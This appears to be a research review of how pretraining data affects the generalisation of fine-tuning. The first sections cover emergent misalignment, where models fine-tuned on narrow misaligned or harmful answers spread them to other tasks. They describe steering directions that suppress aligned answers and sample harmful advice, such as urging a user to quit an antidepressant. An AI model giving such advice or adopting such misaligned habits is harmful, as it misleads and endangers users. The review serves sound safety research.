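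After fine-tuning on the easy task, the models gave misaligned answers 15% to 18% of the time in the other 95 cells, whatever the pretraining share. After fine-tuning on the hard task, the rate rose with the pretraining share, from about 7% at the smallest share to about 15% at the largest. Askin and colleagues also divided each rate by the misaligned rate in the trained cell. This ratio stayed between 0.27 and 0.31 for the easy task but rose from 0.20 to 0.37 for the hard one. They conclude that misaligned behaviour learned from a hard task spreads further when the model has seen more of the misaligned variant in pretraining.

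### How solid the hard-task result is

The ratio is close to relative spread as defined above, except that Askin and colleagues used raw rates, without subtracting the rate at which each aligned model already gave misaligned answers. That starting rate can be substantial. In a related experiment with the same language, the aligned model gave the misaligned answer to 22% of first-or-last prompts across ten domains, two of which it had never seen. A model pretrained mostly on misaligned answers might still give more of them after the aligned stage, so part of the trend could come from differences in the starting rate.

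The easy task provides a partial check for a baseline shift, because both kinds of fine-tuning started from the same four aligned models. If the baseline had risen by eight points, the easy-task score should have risen by about eight points too, unless the easy habit spread less by a similar amount. The score moved by at most three points, so a baseline shift probably explains only part of the rise on the hard task. Publishing the four baselines would show how much it explains.

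Only seven of the 95 cells in Askin and colleagues' "cross-domain" score share a task with the trained cell. Dividing the scores by the ratios implies that the trained cell reached only about 35% to 40% on the hard task. Even if all seven related cells had risen from zero to 40%, they would have added only about 3 points to the average. Most of the eight-point rise in misaligned answers must therefore have come from other tasks. That makes the rise more interesting as a case of broad transfer, but harder to explain by better knowledge of the collecting rule.

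The greater problem is that each share had only one pretraining run. Four results would be in rising order by chance one time in 24, and changing the random seed can alter transfer substantially even when the corpus stays the same. The flat line for the easy task also comes from single runs, although seed variation is unlikely to have hidden a large effect there.

The series also lacks a corpus with none of the misaligned variant, which would have been the closest match to removing a behaviour from natural text. At the other extreme, models pretrained on 100% misaligned answers had never seen an aligned one before the aligned stage, so eight updates in the misaligned direction may have moved them back towards their earlier behaviour. That would be erosion of safety training rather than an inference about which behaviours go together.

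### The corpora contain no link to vary

Two cells would be associated if a misaligned answer in one made a misaligned answer in the other more likely. As Askin and colleagues describe it, the generator contains nothing that could produce this. It has no authors or websites, and it sets the variant of each example by a fixed probability. In a corpus with half of each variant, the next example has a 50% chance of being misaligned even after a misaligned answer. Raising the share to 77.5% raises that chance to 77.5% regardless of the previous answer, so the PMI is zero in both corpora. With 100% misaligned answers, the variant never changes, so one cell's variant can't help predict another's.

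All four corpora are therefore unlinked in the sense needed for a difference in differences, so the experiment can't measure the effect of a link. It does bear on whether a link is necessary, because the habit spread without one. In a further experiment, Askin and colleagues pretrained a model on equal amounts of both variants, then fine-tuned it on misaligned first-or-last answers in one domain. This time they subtracted the baseline. Misaligned answers to the first-or-last task rose by 37 percentage points on average across domains. They also rose by 41 points on the most-or-least-frequent task and by 34 on the ends-or-middle task.

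Fine-tuning even raised misaligned answers to the first-or-last task by 21 to 37 points in two domains that Askin and colleagues had left out of every stage of training. The corpus contained no text from these two domains, so it can't have associated misbehaviour in them with misbehaviour in the trained domain. It did contain the same task, with the same opening tokens, in eight other domains. The model had presumably learned one rule for the task and applied it wherever the task appeared, so changing the rule changed the answers everywhere.

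A defender of the association explanation could reply that the aligned stage created the link. Its 3,000 updates taught the model to give aligned answers in all 96 cells, so the model may have learned a single switch between the variants, which the narrow fine-tuning then flipped. This reply is somewhat plausible, because commercial safety training also covers many tasks together. But a single switch should have changed every task by a similar amount, and five of the other tasks moved by only 0 to 5 points. A better test would use a model aligned in only some of the cells. If the unwanted behaviour spread just as readily to the cells left out, the aligned stage could not have linked them.

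Askin and colleagues also examined activity inside the same model organism, a small model built to show one phenomenon. They compared a misaligned model with its aligned parent and extracted the main direction of difference in their internal activity. Adding this direction to the aligned model at five times its natural strength reduced aligned answers from 96% to 23% across 30 cells, while incoherent answers stayed rare. Subtracting it from the misaligned model worked less well, raising aligned answers only from 55% to 64%. The direction had an effect similar to that of Nadaf's persona directions, although the artificial-language corpus had no authors. This complicates the evidence from inside finished models, because Nadaf's directions may not come from kinds of author in the pretraining text.

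### Tasks matter more than topics

Askin and colleagues argue that the spread of the unwanted behaviour depends much more on the function of the answer than on the subject of the prompt. In a smaller version of the language, with five domains and six tasks, they fine-tuned on misaligned answers to the unique-or-repeated task in one domain. Misaligned answers to that task rose by 84 to 93 points in all five domains, including one whose pattern of steps had almost nothing in common with the trained domain's. The effect on other tasks varied widely. The rise was 59 to 78 points for most-or-least-frequent, 28 to 39 for first-or-last, and about zero for majority.

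The larger language also had a graded test with four tasks. Each task's rule picks the first visited step that belongs to a given set of 32 of the 64 steps, and the set differs between tasks. The trained task's set shares 28, 24 and 16 steps with the other three sets. The habit spread well to other domains when the task stayed the same, but its spread dropped sharply as the overlap between the sets shrank, even in similar domains. An overlap of 16 means the sets are effectively unrelated, since two random halves of 64 steps would share 16 on average.

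Askin and colleagues attribute the uneven spread to shared structure, and they expect tasks that choose a step by position or by counting to affect one another. This fits the strong transfer between tasks that choose the first or last step and tasks that choose the most or least frequent step. Short walks contain few repeated steps, so steps often tie in frequency. The program breaks these ties by the order in which it counted the steps, so the frequency rule often selects a step by its position.

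The majority task doesn't fit, because fine-tuning on the first-or-last task barely affected it even though the two tasks appear to have the same function. Askin and colleagues describe the majority task as structurally distinct, but if the program follows the published rules, the aligned answer in both tasks is always the last step of the walk, and the misaligned answer is nearly always the first. In the majority task, the maps exclude moves from a step to itself, so in walks of three to six steps, a step can fill more than half the places only in a walk of three or five, by taking every odd place, including the last. When no step has a majority, the rule picks the last step anyway. The models may have treated the opening tokens of each task as a separate instruction and learned the same rule twice. "Shared function" would then have to mean shared machinery inside the model, which can't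 be determined from a task's definition.

The relation mentioned earlier, between how well a model knows a task and how far the habit spreads, comes from the six tasks of the smaller language, where the correlation was almost perfect. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model uses one general computation for a well-learned task, so that damage in one domain shows up in all of them, but separate approximations for each domain when it has learned the task poorly. This is plausible and would explain why the collecting habit spread less than the first-or-last habit in most of the corpora. But the tasks covered a narrow range of difficulty. In the full results for this language, the aligned model scored at least 88% in every cell, so it usually got even the "hard" tasks right.

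### The same grid in English

To see whether the pattern holds outside the artificial language, Askin and colleagues made English prompts that combine three domains (health, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising one). Each of the twelve combinations has 4,100 training prompts with harmful answers. In one advice example, a user who feels better after nine months on an antidepressant asks whether to stop taking it, and the assistant says yes. In one summarising example, the assistant turns a warning about holding too much of an employer's stock into praise for the strategy.

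They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on one cell at a time and tested them on all twelve. Harmful answers spread readily from one domain to another but much less evenly between tasks, and they were usually most common when the tested task matched the trained one. For a fourth model, Qwen3-14B, the average rate of harmful answers ranged from 47.8% to 53.4% when grouped by domain, and from 20.4% for summarising to 71.4% for tutoring when grouped by task.

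Part of that gap comes from the tasks. A summary leaves less room for bad advice than an open question does, and Askin and colleagues found that vague prompts, such as one about a personal conflict, drew more harmful answers than tightly constrained ones. They also accepted milder examples as training data for summarising, because too few met the threshold they used elsewhere, but they still applied the stricter threshold when testing the summarising models.

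These models were already pretrained, so the English grid can't show what their corpora contributed. It is evidence against a simple version of the association explanation, in which a habit spreads to topics that share documents with the trained one. If that were right, the distance between health and finance should have mattered more than it did. An explanation based on kinds of author fits the results across domains better, since a careless adviser is probably careless about money as well as medicine. But it doesn't fit the results across tasks as well, because the same person should write careless summaries too.

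Askin and colleagues call it "an open empirical question" whether their prevalence result carries over to natural language. A handful of large pretraining runs, such as those of Tice and colleagues, would be too few to measure a trend like the one for the collecting task.

### Adding a link to the artificial language

Joshi and colleagues did vary the link in their arithmetic experiments, by giving agents either consistent or mixed habits of truthfulness. Besides the test with new agents described earlier, they trained models on equations from four agents and checked whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to predict whether the model was about to give a true answer. They trained the classifier on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. It did better when two agents were truthful on every operator and the other two were untruthful on every operator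 than when each agent was truthful on its own separate set of operators. Its results also varied more from run to run without the consistent agents.

Here too, the corpora differed in prevalence. About half of the equations were true in the first corpus, but at most about 30% could be true in the second, because no operator had more than one truthful agent. This difference confounds the comparison, so the result is only suggestive.

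Another result from Joshi and colleagues may explain why 128 examples were enough to change the habits of Askin and colleagues' models. Just before an arithmetic model answered, a classifier could recover the true answer from its internal activity with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79% to 96%. Accuracy was below 50% for the control, the answer to an unrelated operation. The model had apparently computed both answers before producing one of them. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning need only change which answer the model produces. Similarly, fine-tuning a model pretrained on both variants of the artificial language might only need to change which variant it uses.

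The two designs could easily be combined. Askin and colleagues' models process text in windows of 256 tokens, which hold about eight examples each. In a linked corpus, all the examples in a window would use the same variant, as if one author had written them, with half of the windows aligned and half misaligned. In an unlinked corpus, each example would get its variant at random. Both corpora would contain 50% misaligned answers, but after one misaligned answer, a model trained on the linked corpus should assign a probability near 100% to another in the same window, while a model trained on the unlinked corpus should assign 50%. Comparing the two would directly test whether a shared source makes a narrow habit spread. Training ten models on each corpus would take about 5 billion tokens in total, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used for a single model, and the network is far smaller,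 so a university group could afford the experiment.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trains models on artificial corpora of statements about the distances and other relations between cities. A control corpus contains no statements relating cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere.

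## Artificial corpora in which two groups never meet, and the effect of the random seed

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built the artificial world behind these city corpora. It consists of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, on a flat map whose coordinates are longitude and latitude multiplied by ten. Each city's name is a random number, which gives no hint of its location. A program writes statements such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which means the two cities are 76.9 degrees apart on the map. The statements never include coordinates, but a model trained on them can predict the answers far better if it works out where the cities are.

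The experimenter controls which cities appear together and can check what the model has learned against the true map. In a later experiment, two groups of cities never appeared in the same statement during pretraining, and a skill learned within each group did not carry over to questions that combined the two groups. However, most models trained on an unrestricted corpus also failed this test, because the outcome depends heavily on the random seed.

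### A map learned from relations

Each statement comes from one of seven tasks: finding the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to the other, the angle formed by three cities, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a larger shape, whether one city lies inside the outline of several others, or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross. Each task contributes a million statements. The 5,075 cities form about 12.9 million pairs, so the distance statements can cover at most 8% of them, and the model has to infer the rest.

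Park trained small transformers, the standard type of network for language models, from random weights and looked for the cities' positions in the networks' internal activity. In a model trained on all seven tasks, a simple two-dimensional projection of that activity looked like a map of the world.

Models trained on a single task arranged the cities quite differently. On a similarity index from 0 to 1, some pairs of these models scored as low as 0.48, even excluding the line-crossing task, which no model could learn when trained on it alone. When each model was trained on two tasks, every pair scored above 0.84, including pairs with no task in common. The corpora in such a pair share no statements, but they describe the same cities in the same places, and this association through a shared source was enough to give the models similar internal maps.

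### Adding new cities by fine-tuning

Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the finished seven-task model on them. Each run used 100,000 statements from one task, each involving at least one new city, plus some of the original text to limit forgetting. If the model placed the new cities on its map, it should have been able to answer questions about them in all seven tasks.

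Angle statements substantially improved the answers on every task, but distance statements taught the model only distances. This is surprising, because distances to three known cities that aren't in a line are enough to fix a new city's position, and the fine-tuning set mentioned each new city about a thousand times. The model didn't learn everything that its new data implied, so the inference account of fine-tuning needs some qualification.

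Mixing tasks made the problem clearer. Park expected a mixture of tasks j and k to do as well on any test as the better of the two alone:

improvement(j and k) = max[improvement(j), improvement(k)]

Of the 21 possible pairs of tasks, all those that consistently fell short of this included distance. A probe, here a linear formula that estimates coordinates from the model's activity, also misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much when the mixture included distance. When Atlantis was in the pretraining corpus instead, the probe located it as accurately as any other place, so its position in the ocean didn't cause the error.

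The models trained only on the distance task also resembled the other single-task models least, and Park calls such tasks divergent. Park treats divergence as a warning sign and doesn't claim it causes the failure. Only one of the seven tasks was clearly divergent, so it is hard to know how general the pattern is, although a model with about four times as many weights showed it too.

### Keeping the Americas apart

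Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park extended this world in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They divided 5,175 cities into two groups, the Americas and the rest of the world. In their mixed corpus, statements can combine cities from both groups. The control corpus, which they call "ortho", keeps the two groups in separate statements.

Every model then received the same narrow fine-tuning on a new task. Given four cities, the model must state the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities come from the same group. The test questions combine the groups, for instance by asking for the angle between the line from Lima to Chicago and the line from Lagos to Delhi. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random guessing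 scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10.

Yang and Park pretrained 278 models on the mixed corpus with different random seeds. After fine-tuning, 62 scored above 0.205 on the cross-group questions, and the best reached 0.50. All 30 fine-tuned runs from the never-meet corpus scored between 0.05 and 0.20.

Of the experiments close to the ideal design, this one removes co-occurrence most completely. Nadkarni and colleagues couldn't rule out chains of documents between the terms they had separated, but here no chain of real cities connects the two groups. If every two cities that share a statement are linked, the cities form one connected network in the mixed corpus and two separate networks in the never-meet corpus. The program that writes the text enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on a classifier that could miss cases. A baseline shift is also unlikely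 to distort the comparison, because the task is new and all the mixed-corpus models scored at chance on it before fine-tuning.

The two groups never co-occur in the corpus, but they may still be indirectly associated. Half of the pretraining examples invent up to four places, state their coordinates and then give relations involving them. If those relations also include real cities, they tie both groups to the same coordinate grid, though each invented place appears in only one example. The groups also share the seven tasks and their notation.

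### How many models lie behind the thirty runs

None of the 30 never-meet runs passed the 0.205 threshold, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Yang and Park set the threshold just above those runs' scores, so none of them could have passed. More importantly, 216 of the 278 mixed-corpus models also failed to pass it, so failure is the usual result with either corpus.

Of the 30 runs, 25 come from only five pretrained models, each fine-tuned with five seeds, and the other five are earlier runs. Yang and Park calculate with 95% confidence that the true success rate for the never-meet corpus is below 10%, but this treats all 30 runs as independent. With only five independent models, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 45%. Even if each earlier run had its own pretrained model, making ten in all, the limit would be 26%. The success rate on the mixed corpus was 22%, which is below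 both limits.

One can also ask how often models from the mixed corpus would produce such a poor result:

(216/278)⁵ ≈ 0.28

(216/278)¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

So five mixed-corpus models would all fail about 28% of the time, and ten about 8%. The true figures are somewhat lower, because most of the never-meet models had several fine-tuning runs in which to pass the threshold. Even so, the count alone is weak evidence that separating the groups made transfer harder.

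The models' internal representations give better evidence. Yang and Park found that the never-meet models had learned a separate map for each group, with little to fix how the two fitted together. One would expect this from the corpus, because distances and angles within the Americas don't determine how far the Americas are from Africa. They may not determine how the two maps are rotated relative to each other either, since one of the tasks uses Manhattan distance (the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap), which doesn't change when a map is rotated by 90 degrees. Unless the invented places supply the missing alignment, even an ideal reader of the corpus couldn't answer all the test questions.

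### Supplying the missing relations

Adding the missing information after pretraining did little to help, which suggests that its absence was not the whole problem. Yang and Park fine-tuned never-meet models on all seven original tasks, this time with statements that related the two groups, and then gave them the usual angle task. The average cross-group score was only 0.11, and none of 25 runs passed 0.205. Inside the models, the two maps had blurred together without merging. Mixing in general data during fine-tuning, up to a ratio of 0.5, didn't change the outcome.

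These 25 runs also come from only five pretrained models, so the same caution applies. The accompanying comparison overstates the typical benefit of the mixed corpus. It sets the repaired models' 0.11, and 0.09 for an unrepaired one, against a mixed-corpus model that scored 0.40, close to the top of the 278. Most mixed-corpus models scored much lower. A longer repair might still have joined the maps, since fine-tuning in this comparison ran for only roughly a tenth of the 656,000 updates used in pretraining, at a third of the peak learning rate.

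Copying a better map from another model worked. In this procedure, representation distillation, the recipient continues training on ordinary city statements while an extra penalty pulls its internal activity towards that of a teacher:

penalty = ‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

Here h₅(x) is the list of numbers that the fifth of the model's six layers produces for text x. The penalty continues to apply during fine-tuning. With a teacher pretrained on the mixed corpus, a never-meet model's cross-group score rose from 0.08 to 0.32, even though its fine-tuning examples still kept the groups apart.

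Training the recipient to imitate the teacher's next-character predictions left its score at 0.08. The imitation was fairly successful, raising the agreement between the two models' top predictions from 76% to 81%. Two models can therefore behave similarly on the pretraining text and still learn different things from the same fine-tuning.

The procedure shows that a never-meet model can use a joint map once it has one. It doesn't show that a model can do without information from the mixed corpus, because the copied map contains that information. Yang and Park also copied one good model's representation into eight recipients, two of them trained on the never-meet corpus. Seven recipients' scores rose from between 0.07 and 0.15 to between 0.27 and 0.35, and the eighth's reached 0.20. Each recipient was compared with itself before the copying, so luck in pretraining can't easily explain the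 gains.

### Why a skill differs from a trait

These results concern a geometric skill, not cruelty or carelessness. To compare a line in South America with a line in Asia, a model needs specific information about how two maps fit together. A model that gives harmful advice after training on insecure code doesn't need this kind of information, because it can presumably already give both good and bad advice.

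A missing link in the corpus can therefore stop a skill from spreading without stopping a trait. In Askin and colleagues' models, for example, the unwanted habit spread even to domains left out of training.

The default outcome also differs, because most of the city models didn't generalise across the groups and researchers had to look for the exceptions, whereas emergent misalignment spreads without anyone intending it. A low score means that a city model couldn't generalise, but in a test of emergent misalignment it means that the misalignment didn't spread. A corpus change that damages a model could therefore lower both scores for unrelated reasons.

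Researchers could still use the city world to test directly how a trait spreads. They could fine-tune models to double every distance between American cities, then ask for distances in the rest of the world. A model can double an African distance without a joint map. If the habit spread less in never-meet models than in mixed-corpus models, that would be evidence that co-occurrence helps a habit spread. If it spread equally, the separation would appear to matter for combining knowledge but not for adopting a habit. The test would take little compute because the models already exist and each has fewer than 2 million weights.

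### What the random seed changes

The 278 mixed-corpus models were trained on the same corpus, with the same architecture and training method. Their final pretraining losses, which measure how badly they predict text, all fell within a 5% band. But their cross-group scores after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of them scored 0.30 or more.

Neither of the usual checks would have identified those 15. Only 2 of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. Scores on questions like those in the fine-tuning set were little better as a guide. The median model scored 0.89 on these questions, and many models that did well on them failed the cross-group questions. Yang and Park also compared 266 models at checkpoints with nearly the same loss, and their cross-group scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

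The cause seems to be the map that each model happens to form. Feeding the true coordinates into a model's internal activity throughout training raised its average score from 0.17 to 0.90, while feeding in coordinates shuffled between cities left it at 0.17. These scores aren't comparable with those from the other runs because this experiment used a slightly different set-up.

Yang and Park found a related difference when they penalised changes to a model's own map during fine-tuning. Models with poor maps had learned the within-group task by distorting those maps when there was no penalty, and they struggled to learn even that task once the penalty was added. Accuracy on the task then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 across the 278 models. Models matched on how well they learned the narrow task, as the ideal experiment requires, may therefore still have learned it in different ways.

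For an experiment that compares corpora, this variation is a serious problem. Suppose that two corpora are in fact equally good and a researcher pretrains one model on each. If a share p of all models scores above some line, the two models land on opposite sides of it with probability 2p(1 − p). For the 0.30 line, p is 15/278, or 5.4%, and the probability is about 10%. One time in ten, then, a researcher would find that one corpus "works" and the other doesn't when there is no difference between them. The lower line is worse:

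| Line | Mixed-corpus models above it | Chance that two models from equal corpora fall on opposite sides | Failures in a row needed to make the mixed-corpus rate implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.205 | 62 of 278 (22%) | 35% | 12 |
| 0.30 | 15 of 278 (5.4%) | 10% | 55 |

The last column gives the number of separately pretrained models that would all have to fail for the result to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Twelve never-meet models would have been enough at the lower line, and training that many is feasible at this size. The modest design described earlier, with three models per corpus, would not have been enough, because three models from the mixed corpus would all fail to pass 0.205 about 47% of the time.

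Fine-tuning each model more often is a poor substitute. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the standard deviation of the cross-group score was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of the same model. With n pretrained models and m fine-tuning runs of each, the standard error of a corpus average is:

SE = √(0.036²/n + 0.021²/(n × m))

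Five pretrained models with five fine-tuning runs each give a standard error of 0.017, while 25 models with one run each give 0.008. More fine-tuning runs on the same five models cannot bring the standard error below 0.016, because they do not reduce the error from sampling only five pretraining seeds.

Giving the models for each corpus the same set of seeds probably won't cancel much of this variation. Yang and Park took ten models and pretrained every combination of their initial weights and data orders. A model's original score barely predicted how well its initial weights would do with another order, or its order with other weights. The initial weights of the highest-scoring model averaged only 0.15 with other orders. Each combination had only one pretraining run, so the results are noisy, but they suggest that a good score depends on a particular pairing of weights and order. Changing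 the corpus changes the sequence of examples, which could break that pairing even if the seed stays the same.

It isn't clear that traits vary this much. A skill that needs a well-formed map may be nearly all-or-nothing, whereas a habit might spread to a similar degree in every run. The experiments on harmful behaviour don't yet show how much traits vary between runs, because Askin and colleagues used one pretraining run per corpus in their prevalence experiment, as did Tice and colleagues for their 6.9-billion-weight models.

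### Pythia, and whether training is stable

Part of the result also holds for language models trained on real text. Pythia is a family of open models trained on the Pile, a large collection of English documents. Ten runs with different seeds are available at each of several sizes. Yang and Park fine-tuned the versions with 160 million and 410 million weights on facts about invented people. The text stated which city each of 400 people lived in and which country each city belonged to. For 240 of the people, it also included questions that combined the two facts. The test asked for the country of each of the other 160 people, and guessing would score 0.05.

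Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. The seed also affects scores here, but the best score within each set is less than twice the worst, compared with seven times in the city world. Copying a stronger model's internal activity into the weakest 160-million-weight model raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that used the recipient's own earlier activity as the target reached 0.26.

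In models with 410 million weights, copying from either of two teachers into two weak models near the end of the network beat the same kind of control in 22 of 24 settings. Yang and Park arrived at those settings after an earlier attempt with shallower layers and higher penalties failed, which calls for some caution, but the gains were large and fairly uniform. One of the teachers had scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, so a seed that does poorly under one fine-tuning method may do well under another.

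All the Pythia runs use the same corpus, so they replicate the effects of the seed and of copying a representation, but they do not test the result for corpora in which the two groups never meet.

The variation appears to conflict with *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released most of these runs and concluded that language modelling is "largely stable" across seeds. *PolyPythias* examined 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, as was the linguistic information that probes could find inside the models. Only two runs, both at the largest size, stood out as failures. If those two were among the weak models in the two-fact test, failed training could explain part of the wider range at that size.

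The findings don't contradict each other, because van der Wal and colleagues measured the models before any fine-tuning. Even at that stage, models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

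Measures of gender bias also varied a good deal between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the bias tests are unreliable and that the models differ less than they appear to. They may be right, but bias is the closest thing to a trait that they measured, and whether it really changes with the seed matters a great deal for the association explanation.

Pretraining loss varies even less. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008. But a similar loss doesn't imply similar predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then moved apart as they began to use context. The larger ones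 then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

The disagreement was greatest for rare tokens and for content words, such as nouns and verbs. On rare tokens, models could differ more at the end of training than at the start. Concealed vulnerabilities and cruel advice are presumably rare in most corpora too, so what a model learns about them may depend more on the seed than its average accuracy suggests. Larger models slowly converged, so the problem may shrink with size, but Fehlauer and colleagues tested no model above 410 million weights.

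Average test performance can hide variation between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines the effect of training a model on an artificial language before ordinary text. At 3 billion weights, average test performance rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A researcher with only one seed could have reported either a slight harm to grammar or a slight benefit.

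## Natural corpora with material removed

In the city world, a program wrote every statement and could keep two groups of cities apart. With natural text, researchers can only delete what a parser or classifier recognises, and the remaining text may still contain the association they meant to remove. In grammar experiments, for example, models trained without a construction usually still learn its rules from related sentences. Deleting a whole field of knowledge can change how later fine-tuning generalises, but probably because the model is unfamiliar with the field's vocabulary rather than because an association was broken.

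### Removing a grammatical construction

An English verb agrees with the main noun of its subject. "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" is correct and "A sketch of lights don't appear" is not, even though the plural "lights" comes right before the verb. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can get this right if its training text contained no subjects of that form.

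The researchers ran a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, on 3.05 million sentences from English Wikipedia. They then deleted every sentence in which a prepositional phrase, such as "of lights", modified the subject. They preferred filters that were too broad, since losing some harmless sentences mattered less than leaving the construction in. They made 14 other corpora the same way, each filtered to remove a different construction. They cut all 15, and the unfiltered original, to 2.4 million sentences each. On each corpus, they trained five transformers with about 67 million weights and five LSTMs, an older type of network, all from scratch.

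The test was BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each filter, Patil and colleagues looked at the matching tests and calculated:

accuracy change = accuracy after filtered corpus − accuracy after full corpus

The average change was −4.6 points for the transformers and −5.4 for the LSTMs, so the models had learned most of what they knew about these constructions from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that don't contain the construction but help infer its rule. In the "sketch of lights" example, other sentences show that verbs agree with the main noun, and sentences that use the phrase as an object, such as "he bought a sketch of lights", show which noun is the main one.

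The average combines very different results. One filter removed sentences whose subjects contained prepositional phrases. It deleted 18.5% of the sentences and lowered the transformers' scores by 7.9 points and the LSTMs' by 23.2. Another removed sentences with "ever" or similar words after "only", such as "Only Bill would ever complain". It deleted just 0.09% of the sentences, but on one of its two tests the transformers' scores fell by 29.3 points and the LSTMs' by 6.9. The amount of deleted text is therefore a poor guide to the effect, and the same deletion can affect one architecture much more than another.

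Some of the small changes in accuracy are also weak evidence that the deletion had little effect. On one test of reflexive pronouns, the transformers scored 39% after the full corpus, which is worse than guessing, and about 42% after the filtered one. They hadn't learned the rule from the full corpus, so the test couldn't show whether filtering weakened it. Both kinds of model scored 100% on pairs such as "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" and "Ann thinks that herself looks like Sue", with or without the direct evidence. But removing that evidence reduced the average gap in log-probability between the two sentences from 8.3 to below 5, so it did weaken the models' preference for the grammatical sentence.

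One filter comes close to deleting a co-occurrence by removing sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" stood directly before a noun from the test list. The model never read "these horses" but still read both words elsewhere. The transformers' accuracy on the four matching tests changed by between +0.2 and −3.8 points. A model can learn from verbs that "horses" is plural and from other nouns that "these" goes with plurals, and combine the two. Nadkarni and colleagues suspected similar indirect inference when their models learned facts whose terms no longer appeared in the same document.

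### The same deletion in child-sized corpora

Wikipedia is large and formal, so its indirect evidence might be unusually rich. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) used corpora closer to what a young child hears. These were about three quarters transcribed speech and had 10, 30 or 50 million words. The researchers tested four kinds of rule that some linguists consider unlearnable from such input without inborn knowledge of grammar. One version of each corpus had no sentences that gave direct evidence for these rules. The other version included those sentences at their natural rate and had the same total number of sentences.

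These are the transformers' scores after 10 million words, where guessing would give 50%:

| Rule | Direct evidence removed | Direct evidence restored |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what a question word can refer to | 68.2% | 67.9% |
| Forming yes-or-no questions | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Which noun a reflexive pronoun refers to | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 77.7% | 64.9% |

Without direct evidence, the models did better than chance on all four, though only barely on two, and restoring the evidence had no consistent effect at any size. But they fell short of full mastery. Even after 100 million words, the transformers reached only 73% on reflexive pronouns, while children get about 90% right by the age of six.

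The "wanna" result is the most useful for designing a deletion experiment. Yang and colleagues count no direct evidence for this rule in children's input, so the restored sentences concerned other constructions, yet the score still differed by 13 points. They suggest that deleting ordinary questions made "wanna" more prominent among those that remained. Chance may also have contributed, since each score averages only three seeds and the lower score varied considerably among them. Whatever the cause, a deletion aimed at other constructions coincided with a large change in the "wanna" score, and a placebo removal helps to measure such side effects.

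*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) as an example of weak generalisation.

### Where the indirect evidence lies

Dai and colleagues searched for the other sentences from which a model learns a rule. They trained five transformers on the Wikipedia corpus that Patil and colleagues had used, and estimated how much each of its 2.44 million sentences supported each of 15 constructions.

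They used influence functions, which approximate what would happen to a score if one training sentence were missing:

f(without sentence i) − f(with it) ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here N is the number of training sentences and f is the model's loss on the BLiMP pairs, which is lower when the model more strongly prefers the grammatical sentences. The vector gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on sentence i with respect to the weights, q is the gradient of f, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss. A sentence gets a high score if learning to predict it also strengthens the model's preference for grammatical sentences. Dai and colleagues rescaled the scores so that sentences with unusually large gradients would not dominate the ranking.

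They then used Patil and colleagues' filters to set aside the direct evidence, and deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. Each retrained model started with the same initial weights as its counterpart and was trained on the remaining sentences in the same order. As a well-matched control, they trained other models with 60,000 randomly chosen sentences removed, which had the same lengths and similar word frequencies.

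Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the placebo did for every construction in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another construction's. For the five constructions with at least 60,000 direct examples, deleting 60,000 of those examples lowered accuracy less than deleting the indirect ones.

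One rule concerns sentences like "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", in which "themselves" has to match "patients" and not "couch". An influential sentence for this rule was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a reflexive pronoun and a matching subject, but lacks the relative clause that the filter required. Such partial matches were typical. In the 11 constructions where the comparison was possible, influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. In vocabulary, they were only slightly closer to the test sentences than random sentences were.

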